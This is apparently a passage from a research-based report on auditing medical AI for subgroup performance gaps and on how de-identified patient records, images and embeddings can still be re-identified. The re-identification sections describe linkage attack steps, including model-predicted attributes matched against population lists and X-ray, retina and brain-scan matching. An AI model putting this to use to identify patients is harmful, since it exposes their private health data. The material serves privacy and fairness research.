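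The team's main measure, an "equity-scaled" score, makes the results look more decisive. It divides overall performance by one plus the gap, so a change of units can change which model ranks higher. For the age gap in GREEN, FairLLaVA gets 34.3/(1 + 12.3), or 2.6, and LLaVA-Rad gets 2.0. On a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the results are 0.343/1.123 and 0.358/1.169, and LLaVA-Rad is very slightly ahead. FairLLaVA wins five of the table's six comparisons on the 0 to 100 scale but only one on the 0 to 1 scale. The separate gaps and overall scores are therefore a better guide than the combined score.

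FairLLaVA can write a report without a patient's race, sex or age, but training it requires these labels, which many hospital datasets lack. Bhosale and colleagues suggest predicting missing labels from the X-rays. On MIMIC, existing software could do this with an AUROC of 0.95 for sex and 0.89 for race. A hospital that took this approach would create sensitive data about patients who may never have disclosed it, and prediction errors could affect some groups more than others.

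## How a subgroup audit is carried out

Some of the gaps in the previous sections were no larger than chance would produce, and others reflected differences in hospital, age or threshold. A subgroup audit is a planned comparison of a model's performance between patient groups, with steps that help rule out such explanations:

1. Name the decision that the model will influence and the harm that an error would cause.
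2. Choose the patient groups and the performance measures.
3. Check the reference labels, meaning the diagnoses or outcomes that count as correct.
4. Fix the decision threshold on data that play no further part in the audit.
5. Compute each group's results on new patients, with confidence intervals.
6. Compare the groups again among patients of similar age and illness at the same hospital.
7. Examine combined groups, such as Black women.
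8. Repeat the audit at another hospital.
9. Keep measuring after doctors start to use the model.

### Decisions to make before seeing results

Auditors choose which error rates to compare across subgroups based on the harm each error can cause. For a model that detects blood clots in the lung, a missed clot can kill and a false alarm can lead to needless blood thinners, so an auditor would compare underdiagnosis rates first and false positive rates second.

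An auditor who chooses the fairness measure after seeing the results can pick one that supports the conclusion they want. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a pneumonia model with an AUROC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Its developers retrained it with balanced numbers of men and women and a penalty for encoding sex. This narrowed some gaps but widened the sensitivity gap, because sensitivity improved more in men. The developers could have called the retrained model a success or a failure, depending on the measure they chose.

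AUROC alone is not enough for a subgroup audit, because it does not measure performance at a specific threshold. *A4-MR* (2026) describes an MRI model whose AUROC for Alzheimer's disease was 87% for women and 89% for men, with no significant difference by sex or age. But a single threshold did not work equally well across ages.

Errors in the reference labels can create an apparent performance gap between groups. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients in both group A and group B. All of group A's labels are correct, but 30% of the group B patients labeled "ill" are actually healthy. Measured sensitivity is then 90% in group A but 66% in group B (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%), a 24-point gap caused entirely by the label errors. To check for this, clinicians can reread a random sample of cases from each group without seeing the model's output.

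The threshold must be set on separate patients, because if an auditor tries many thresholds on the test patients and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is small partly by chance. Askari and Golnari set their thresholds on one set of patients and measured gaps on another. They also decided in advance to use the largest group for each attribute as the reference, and compared every other group with it.

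### How large a gap chance can produce

The uncertainty in a group's measured sensitivity depends on how many ill patients the group contains, not on its total size. If the true sensitivity is p and the group has n ill patients, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 ill patients and a true sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a sensitivity between about 69% and 91%, which is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

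This formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a model finds all ten ill patients in a group, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the sensitivity were certain. The Wilson method, a common alternative, gives 72% to 100%.

Suppose a second group has 500 ill patients and the same true sensitivity. The difference in measured sensitivity has a standard error of √(0.16/50 + 0.16/500), or 5.9 points. Its average size is about 0.8 times that, so the two groups' measured sensitivities will differ by nearly 5 points on average even though the model serves both groups equally well.

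Many audits report the best group's result minus the worst group's. This gap cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every group has the same result, so chance raises it on average. The effect grows with the number of groups. The table shows the average gap when the true sensitivity is 80% in every group.

| Number of groups | 50 ill patients in each | 500 ill patients in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 2 points |
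| 4 | 12 points | 4 points |
| 8 | 16 points | 5 points |

A minimum group size that counts all patients does not guarantee enough positive cases for a reliable estimate. *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark for intensive-care models, requires at least 50 patients per group but warns that this may include too few positive cases. It reports race gaps of 0.080 to 0.513 in the area under the precision-recall curve. If 10% of a group of 50 die, sensitivity is calculated from five deaths, and detecting one more would raise it by 20 percentage points.

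To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 246 ill patients in each group, or about 2,460 patients per group if 10% have the disease. Showing that two groups are equally well served takes more patients. Even if the measured gap in sensitivity is zero, each group needs about 490 ill patients to keep the 95% interval within 5 points either way. A nonsignificant result from a small audit is therefore poor evidence of equal performance.

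### Resampling patients instead of images

The calculations above assume that the results are independent, which is not true when one patient has several images. Suppose 50 ill patients have ten X-rays each, and the model is either right or wrong about all of a patient's X-rays. The 500 images then contain no more information about sensitivity than one image per patient would, but a calculation that treats them as independent gives an interval of ±3.5 points instead of ±11.

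Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this error with a bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient comes up.
2. Compute each group's result in this sample and subtract the group's original result.
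3. Take the highest of these differences minus the lowest. This is a gap due to chance alone.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often the chance gap is at least as large as the observed one.

For example, suppose the original sensitivities are 84% in group A and 78% in group B, a gap of 6 points. In one sample, they are 82% and 81%, which differ from the original results by −2 and +3 points, so the chance gap is 5 points. If 240 of the 1,000 samples have a chance gap of 6 points or more, the p-value is about 0.24, and the observed gap could easily be due to chance.

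The team tested the method by shuffling the race labels among patients, so that any remaining race gap was due to chance. A correct test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

When there was no race gap in false positive rate, an auditor who counted images would therefore still have found a "significant" one about half the time.

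Lotfinia and colleagues also examined gaps from nine published studies, using an approximate test because they lacked the original scores. Only one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit of 13 diseases, four patient attributes and three measures involves 156 comparisons. Even if the model served all groups equally, about eight would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

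The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. It makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many real gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of significant findings that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit equal to 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons.

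| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The auditor finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, here 3, and counts that comparison and all those ranked before it as significant. Without a correction, four of the five comparisons would be significant, and with the Bonferroni correction, only the first would be. Whichever correction is used, it has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the final report. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance makes the correction less strict and improves the chance of detecting a real gap.

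### When adjustment hides a disparity

Comparing similar patients can keep an audit from attributing a gap to the wrong characteristic. In the data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays for Medicare but only 32% for private insurance. Within a hospital, the false positive rate typically differed by 8.9 percentage points between insurance groups, when chance would produce a gap of about 2.0. Within age bands, the gap was 6.3 points, when chance would produce 5.4. Most of the apparent insurance gap was therefore probably an age gap. Adjusting for age also splits patients into smaller groups, which increases the gap expected by chance and makes real gaps harder to detect.

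Adjustment can also hide the disparity the audit is meant to find. In the earlier example of unequal access to scans, the gap vanished when the auditor compared only patients with the same data. Adjusting for hospital can do the same if group B more often goes to hospitals with old scanners, where the model misses a larger share of ill patients in both groups. This adjustment is right for testing whether the model treats similar patients alike, but wrong for testing whether group B is worse off, because it removes the effect of group B's worse access to good scanners.

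The same problem arises with disease severity. If patients in one group arrive later because they have trouble getting an appointment, comparing only equally severe cases removes the effect of that delay from the results. Age is usually safer to adjust for, since poor care does not affect a patient's age, although a model that performs poorly on young patients still needs fixing. An auditor should report results with and without adjustment and explain why each factor might differ between the groups.

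### Combined groups and the three-task study

A model can look fair when patients are grouped by race or by sex alone, but not when they are grouped by both. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% for White women and Black men and 70% for White men and Black women, with equal numbers of ill patients in each group. Sensitivity is then 80% for each race and 80% for each sex, and the 20-point gap appears only when patients are grouped by both race and sex.

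Combined groups quickly become small. Two sexes, four racial groups, four age bands and three types of insurance make 96 combinations. If 10% of 10,000 patients are ill, the average combination has about ten ill patients. Choosing a few combinations in advance, based on known problems in care, is therefore better than searching all 96 for the worst.

Scores for small subgroups can be very uncertain, as in Roller and colleagues' study of three clinical tasks. Their model for predicting death in intensive care did worse for Black patients than for White patients. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57 for women and only 0.36 for Black women. Black patients made up 9% of the data, and 9% of them died. If about 45% of them were women, only about four in every 1,000 patients were Black women who died, so the 0.36 is very uncertain. The model scored 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.62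 for White patients, but the team's bootstrap test found no significant difference between the two groups.

The second task was to predict kidney transplant failure at a German centre. AUROC was almost the same for men (0.95) and women (0.94), but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women. The precision-recall area also differed by patient age and by whether the kidney came from a living donor, which an audit limited to race and sex would have missed. Roller and colleagues suggest that the score may be lower in older patients because the usual blood test for kidney function is less reliable in frail people with little muscle.

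The third task was to assign an urgency level to patients arriving by ambulance at a German emergency department. The model identified 86% of all patients in the most urgent category, but only 78% of the children and 67% of the patients with no recorded age. Its sensitivity was similar for men (87%) and women (85%), but only 16% of the women it placed in this category belonged there, compared with 27% of the men. A manual check suggested that about 30% of the recorded urgency levels, on which these figures depend, were wrong.

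### An audit of three models on INSPECT

*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* (2026) applies several of these steps to INSPECT, the Stanford collection of CT scans and health records. INSPECT has 4,689 scans with a blood clot in the lung and 18,559 without, according to *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (2026). The audited models had to detect clots and predict seven outcomes: death and readmission within one, six and 12 months, and high blood pressure in the lungs within 12 months.

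The auditors froze three public encoders (MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP) and used their embeddings to make the predictions. All three detected clots with an AUROC of about 0.68, below the 0.72 of an older network built for CT scans.

Gaps between age groups were larger than those between races or sexes on all eight tasks. Depending on the encoder, the underdiagnosis rate, meaning the share of patients with a clot whom the model missed, was 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% for those aged 75 to 90.

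Clots are probably rarer in younger patients, so a shared threshold could explain part of this gap, but not all of it. For MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, AUROC among younger patients was 0.508, barely better than chance. If such a model misses 80% of young patients with clots, it probably flags about 20% of young patients whether or not they have clots. Lowering the threshold until it flags 80% of those with clots would also flag roughly 80% of those without.

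Sampling error is also unlikely to explain such a low AUROC. Even if the test set had only 60 young patients with a clot and 300 without, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.43 to 0.59, well below the overall 0.68.

In the companion study, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, adding health records barely improved performance, raising AUROC by at most 0.003 in all but one case, where the gain was 0.017. The study concludes that fusion cannot make up for weak image embeddings. This may be too general, because in the MIMIC study described earlier, the health record predicted deterioration much better than the X-ray did. The small gains could also reflect how the INSPECT team represented the records.

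The auditors then trained the models to hide age from a second network that tried to predict it. For MedImageInsight, the age gap in underdiagnosis fell from 33 to 7 points, and AUROC fell by only 0.011. For BiomedCLIP, the change was not statistically significant. The gap can also shrink because a model misses more clots in older patients, which does not help younger ones. A hospital would need the underdiagnosis rates for each age group before and after this training, and a test on patients from outside Stanford.

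### Tests that change one word

When a model reads text, an auditor can run the same case twice and change only the patient's stated race or sex. If the output changes consistently, that word must be the cause, because everything else is identical. The auditor does not need to find comparable patients and can easily test combinations of race and sex. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on emergency triage for bias by sex and race together. In a 2025 study described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, language models sometimes recommended different treatments for the same condition depending on the patient's background.

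Such tests can reveal a difference that a comparison of accuracy misses. In *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang tested teams of language models on 120 emergency cases from MIMIC. They wrote versions of each case that differed in a single word, such as "Black" or "White" before "male". Each team had five copies of the same model. Each copy chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then revised it over two rounds after reading some of the others' answers. A final step used the copies' answers to make the decision. The researchers tested five models in four team layouts, which differed in which answers each copy could read, and ran every combination three times.

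In all 20 combinations, the Black version of a case received more urgent triage on average than the White version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. These averages are small because most decisions did not change. With Llama in one layout, the Black version was triaged more urgently in 22 of 360 pairs and the White version in none, an average difference of 0.061. Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent triage than White ones in nearly every combination.

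Accuracy was almost the same for the Black and White versions, with average errors that differed by less than 0.05 of a level. Two cases show how this can happen. In each, the team assigns level 3 to the White version and level 2 to the Black version. The correct level is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so each version is right once and wrong once. An audit of accuracy therefore finds no gap, although the word "Black" makes the decision more urgent both times.

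Several obvious remedies failed. Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the text it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the earlier answers already reflected race. Warning every copy about bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. In a further run with two of the models, the copies also explained their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations given for differing decisions mentioned race.

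Wang and colleagues recommend giving each copy a different version of the patient's description, so that the copies have to reconcile their answers. When every copy read all the others, this reduced the remaining difference between the copies that saw "Black" and those that saw "White" by 67% to 94%, but when each copy read only the one before it, the difference grew for three of the five models. A simpler remedy, removing race from the text for all copies from the start, eliminated the gap by design and left accuracy about the same, though it would not remove indirect clues to race in a real record.

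The evidence is strong for the overall direction and weaker for the differences between layouts. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and all 20 combinations use the same 120 cases. In one layout with the model Mistral, the Black version was more urgent in 20 pairs and the White version in 13. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 30% of the time. The claim that every model has a layout that amplifies bias often depends on a few decisions.

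*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Jarrett and colleagues that seems to contradict this result. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked language models whom to treat first, then added a detail to the summary of the patient who got worse. Across 221,556 comparisons, details about race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift. But describing the patient as a frequent visitor reversed the correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%.

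The two findings are compatible. Jarrett and colleagues looked for details that pushed a patient in danger down the queue, whereas in *Disparity Laundering* the word "Black" moved patients up. More urgent care may help the patient who receives it, but it can make others wait longer, and it should be given for medical reasons.

### What these tests miss in images

Changing "Black" to "White" in the text leaves the X-ray unchanged, and Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network can recognise race from the image itself. A model that ignores the text may therefore give the same answer for both words and still use race. Removing demographic terms from the training data may not help either. When Lotfinia and colleagues deleted them from the reports used to train some of their encoders, the typical race gap in false positive rate was 9.2 points, about the same as for encoders trained on the original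 data.

Software can make an image resemble one from another group, but it may also change signs of disease. Nobody can check the result against a real X-ray of the same person with a different race. Shortcut testing, which varies how strongly a model encodes race, avoids this problem but requires retraining the model.

Tests that change the patient's description also miss errors already in the record. If an oximeter has read too high on a patient's dark skin, both versions of the case contain the same wrong number, so the model gives the same answer to both. An audit therefore needs outcomes from real patients in each group as well as altered cases.

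### How often hospitals and manufacturers do this

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report checking it for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. The table covers only those that reported using them.

| Type of check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
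|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Hospitals reported this themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and "evaluated for bias" could mean anything from a full audit to a single comparison. Only about half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, location and similar characteristics, but hospitals that take AI oversight seriously may still have been more likely to reply.

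Monitoring takes longer when a group is small. A hospital that sees five ill patients from one group each month needs ten months to collect 50, and even then can measure sensitivity only to within about 11 percentage points. Acting on the model's alerts can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. If a doctor treats a flagged patient in time and prevents the predicted emergency, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

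Device makers rarely publish the race or ethnicity of the patients in their test data. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, in which only 3.6% of the public summaries gave this information. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a figure of 15.5% for the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Both figures cover only whether the summaries described the test patients, which is easier than reporting how well the device worked for each group.

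*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products it examined that were approved in Japan. It found results by scanner manufacturer for three products, one of which detected 65% of lung nodules on one make of scanner and 69% on another.

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports the newest American figures, from an August 2026 study of 1,357 devices. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission. Many of the available studies had small, uniform patient groups and few subgroup analyses.

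The EU AI Act will require subgroup monitoring and documentation for high-risk medical devices, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

US federal requirements are narrowing, leaving more of the auditing to hospitals. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) advises hospital leaders to check for bias before buying a model and to use the contract to require evidence from the vendor. Runquist also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. These hospitals may treat too few patients from some groups to measure a performance gap themselves, and would then depend on the vendor's figures or on pooling data with other hospitals.

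## What de-identification removes and what remains

Hospitals that pool data for an audit have to share patient records, and they usually remove names and other identifying details first. Someone could still identify a patient by comparing the remaining details with other data. But removing too many of these details makes the audit less useful, because some are needed to compare groups.

### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous records

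Suppose a record describes a woman born on 4 May 1961 who lives in ZIP code 10027. Pseudonymisation replaces her name with a code, such as P-4471, and the hospital keeps the key that links the two. De-identification removes or alters details according to a stated rule, for example by deleting her name and shortening her birth date to 1961. The record is anonymised only if nobody can identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use, however it was altered. A de-identified record may therefore not be anonymous.

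In the United States, the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows hospitals to share de-identified records. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two permitted methods, Safe Harbor and expert determination. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove 18 kinds of identifier.

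| Type of detail | What the hospital must remove |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses |
| Personal numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
| Devices and internet | Vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses |
| Body | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, full-face photographs and comparable images |
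| Place | Any area smaller than a state, except the first three ZIP digits if more than 20,000 people live there |
| Time | All dates except the year, and exact ages over 89 |
| Other | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

According to the *HIPAA De-Identification Guide* (Henry, 2024), the hospital must also remove these details for relatives, employers and household members, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

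Under expert determination, a person with statistical training decides which details can stay. The expert has to conclude that the recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone, even with other information that is reasonably available. The rule sets no number for "very small".

Under European law, whether a record is anonymous depends on whether anyone could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, given the cost, time, available technology and other data someone could obtain. The same record can be anonymous for one holder and not for another. A coded record is personal data for the hospital that has the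 key, but it may be anonymous for a research institute that works independently and cannot get the key. A contract that forbids identification is not enough by itself to make the record anonymous.

Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) summarises three checks that the draft proposes. No combination of details should single out one person, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to deduce specific, meaningful information about an individual. Data are anonymous if they pass all three checks and need further analysis if they fail any of them.

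### How linkage works

Linkage means matching a nameless record with other data about the same person. If the other data include a name, the match identifies the patient. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Latanya Sweeney used public records in this way to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts. She also estimated that birth date, sex and ZIP code together single out 87% of Americans. Her work influenced the Safe Harbor rule.

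A rough calculation shows why ZIP code, birth date and sex are enough to identify most people. In a ZIP code of 8,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. On average, only 0.14 other residents share a given person's combination, and the probability that nobody does is e^(−0.14), or about 87%. This matches Sweeney's figure exactly, partly by luck, because real ZIP codes vary in size.

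Safe Harbor leaves only the birth year and a larger area. In an area with 20,000 residents and 160 combinations of birth year and sex, about 125 people share each combination, so a medical detail may be needed to single someone out. If the record also mentions a condition that affects one person in 1,000, the chance that anyone else in that group has it is about 12%. A neighbour who knows of the patient's condition could probably pick out her record.

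### The New York University study

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a language model could guess the details that software had removed. They used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and simulated an attack:

1. Remove identifiers from the notes with Philter, a widely used program.
2. Train a small language model, BERT, on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict six details: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the neighbourhood's income is above the median, and whether insurance is public or private.
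3. Predict these details for patients whose notes the model has not seen.
4. Find everyone in a named database who matches the predictions, and pick one person at random.

The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Its ability to predict the borough depended on what it could read.

| Information available to the model | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
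| De-identified note | 0.784 |
| Identified note | 0.828 |

De-identification therefore removed only a small part of the information about where patients live. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural, because the medical content itself is related to identity. The result for diagnosis supports this, since a clinical dataset without diagnoses would be of little use. But the 0.784 may overstate how much information would remain if Safe Harbor were applied perfectly, because Philter can miss identifiers and a note might reveal which of the system's three sites treated the patient.

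The highest estimated risk of identifying a patient was 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. An attacker who always guessed the most common categories would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time, so reading the notes raised the risk about 37-fold.

The significance of a 0.34% success rate depends first on the length of the list the attacker searches. The test set contained about 17,000 patients, so the attack would name about 58 of them correctly and the rest wrongly, and the attacker would not know which matches were right. Jiang and colleagues apply the same rate to all urban Americans and arrive at more than 800,000 people. This extrapolation is doubtful because the rate should fall as the list grows. The baseline of 0.0091%, which is the chance that a random pick from the list is right, is about 1 in 11,000, so the list was probably about the size of the test set. On a list ten times as long, each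 group of matching people would be about ten times as large, and the risk would fall to about 0.03%. Attacking ten times as many patients would still produce only about 58 correct matches.

The attacker also needs labeled notes for training and a complete list of the hospital's patients with all six details. Voter rolls include names, addresses, birth dates and sex, but not insurance or the month of a hospital visit. Someone with the full list would probably be an insider or have stolen data from the hospital or an insurer.

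Other assumptions make the estimate too low. A real attacker would search the matching group for people who fit the rest of the note, perhaps on social media, rather than pick at random. Current language models are also far more capable than BERT. And 0.34% is an average for this particular attack, so the risk is low for a typical patient but could be much higher for one with a rare disease.

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, obtained a much higher figure. Their system matched notes on heart failure patients at another New York hospital to several thousand profiles, which could include birth date, address and record number. It identified 9% of the notes even after the best of three programs had masked everything it recognised as identifying. However, the team had selected notes that mentioned many of these details, after an initial attempt with each patient's first note was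 only 5% accurate. Philter masked identifying information less effectively than the best program, which is another reason to suspect that software errors contributed to the NYU result.

### Images that identify the patient

An image still shows the patient's anatomy after the name is removed from the file. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. They used the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network reached an AUROC of 0.994 and was correct for 95.6% of pairs. An attacker who has a named X-ray from one clinic could therefore use it to find the same patient's record in a public dataset.

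Retinal photographs are similarly distinctive. A March 2026 commentary by Santos and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* refers to a 2025 study with "re-identification rates up to 94 per cent", according to The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?*. That study used foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many tasks. Santos and colleagues present no new measurements, but they argue that predicting someone's age or sex is not the same as identifying them. They consider linkage unlikely without deliberate intent and a lot of additional data, as AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* reports.

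Critics of the 2025 study argued that near-duplicate photographs could explain its result, since two pictures taken minutes apart are easy to match. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, removed such duplicates and still found the right eye among thousands in 97.2% to 99.7% of searches, depending on the dataset. For the lower-quality half of the images in one dataset, the rate was 93.5%. This shows that people can be identified from the retina itself. It doesn't settle the dispute about foundation models, because the team trained its system specifically to match patients, with the aim of finding misfiled images.

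*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings could be used to match brain scans of the same person taken between two weeks and several years apart. The encoders had not been trained to recognise individuals, but the most revealing ones found the right person in up to 99% of searches in one dataset and more than 90% in another. These datasets contained only 69 and 150 people, so the rates would probably be lower in a large hospital. The results still show that sharing embeddings instead of scans doesn't guarantee anonymity.

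Head scans carry an additional risk because they can show the face. Bajar and colleagues describe work by Boutet and colleagues (2023), who reconstructed faces from brain scans and matched them to public photographs. Defacing software can remove the face from a scan, but the shape of the brain remains. In an earlier test of four defacing methods, Bajar and colleagues still matched 66% to 73% of people by their brain features.

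Defacing is still useful because an attacker can find photographs of many people online but would need another scan of the same person's brain to match the brain itself. Safe Harbor covers full-face photographs and biometric identifiers, but its examples of biometric identifiers are fingerprints and voice prints. It is unclear whether a chest X-ray also counts if it can identify a patient the way a fingerprint can.

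### Why several modalities make a record more distinctive

Each additional modality can rule out more of the people who might match a record. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, of whom about 625 share a given sex and birth year. If one in 100 of these has the diagnosis in the notes, about six remain. If one in 20 of those has a similar laboratory result, the expected number falls to 0.3. This calculation assumes the clues are independent, which isn't always true. For example, a high blood sugar reading rules out few patients already known to have diabetes.

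An image can also connect datasets that have no other details in common. Suppose an eye-screening dataset pairs retinal photographs with patients' neighbourhoods, and a hospital dataset pairs retinal photographs with psychiatric notes. Matching a patient's photographs links their notes to their neighbourhood, and together these may be enough to identify the patient. An attacker may not need separate software for each kind of image, since *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (2025) describes one model that matches patients in several.

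The evidence for these risks is partly indirect. Researchers have measured how well images can be matched and how much notes reveal, but in separate experiments. *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* warns that holding images, text and other data together raises the risk, but does not measure the increase. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites an estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. That estimate supports the general principle that combining data makes people easier to identify, but it covers demographic details, not scans combined with notes.

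### Software that misses some names more often

Hospitals have too many notes to check by hand, so they rely on software to remove identifiers. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) tested several programs on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC and 204 Canadian referral letters. The programs found between 69% and 99% of the identifying words. Llama 3.3, a language model, did best, missing 66 of 7,280 identifying words in the letters, or about one word for every three letters. On the MIMIC summaries, even the most sensitive program missed 3.5 identifying words per summary.

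The programs also deleted medical information. In the letters, 80% of the words that one program, ClinicalBERT, removed were not identifiers. Aghakasiri and colleagues inserted computer-generated identifiers into the notes and did not compare patient groups, so their results cannot show which patients' names the software misses.

In *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine de-identification methods work equally well on names from different demographic groups. They created 16 sets of names that differed by race, gender, popularity and decade of popularity, and inserted them into 100 clinical note templates. Most of the methods showed significant performance differences along most of these dimensions. Names that are also ordinary words caused some of the errors. Further training on clinical text with more diverse names reduced the gaps.

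A small difference in accuracy between groups can matter a lot when a note repeats a name. Suppose software finds 99% of name mentions for group A and 95% for group B, and each note mentions the patient's name five times. If the errors are independent, at least one mention remains in 5% of notes for group A and 23% for group B. In practice, software may miss the same unusual name every time, which would concentrate the harm on fewer people.

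A missed name can identify a patient without any linkage to other data, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection. Under the EDPB draft's stricter approach, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If software protects group A but regularly leaves names from group B in the notes, the whole dataset is not anonymous.

### What an audit loses

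Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove race, ethnicity or sex. Morris and colleagues list all three as details that HIPAA does not treat as identifiers, unlike birth dates and ZIP codes. A de-identified dataset can therefore support an audit by race, but the limits on place, time and age make other comparisons harder.

Losing full ZIP codes matters most for measuring socioeconomic position. Average income per person in New York's ZIP codes ranges from about $13,500 to $175,000, according to maps by Jiang and colleagues. In Manhattan, ZIP codes in parts of Harlem and the Upper East Side share their first three digits, so records de-identified under Safe Harbor can't distinguish residents of these areas by address.

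Comparing larger areas can hide most of a gap between neighbourhoods. Suppose a model finds 70% of ill patients from poor neighbourhoods and 90% from rich ones. If 60% of ill patients in one three-digit area and 40% in another come from poor neighbourhoods, and the rest come from rich ones, sensitivity is 78% in the first area and 82% in the second. An auditor comparing the two areas sees a gap of 4 points instead of 20.

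A hospital can reduce this loss by adding a broad income band to each record before it deletes the ZIP code. The exact median income would be riskier, because few ZIP codes share the same value and an attacker could use it to look up the ZIP code.

If a hospital removes the month and day from dates, an auditor can't check whether a model became worse for one group after a software update in June or during a winter flu season. The hospital can still report lengths of time, such as three days between admission and surgery. Combining all ages over 89 into one category affects fewer patients, but it prevents an auditor from checking whether a model that works for 90-year-olds also works for 98-year-olds.

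Keeping race in the data can also expose small groups more than large ones. Suppose the earlier area with 20,000 residents is 60% White and 1% Native American. On average, 75 White residents share each combination of birth year and sex, but only about one Native American resident does. Safe Harbor would allow a hospital to publish all these details, provided it did not know that the details could identify someone. An expert might instead merge Native American patients into an "other" category. This would protect them better, but an auditor could no longer tell whether the model works for them.

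## Which patients a trained model exposes

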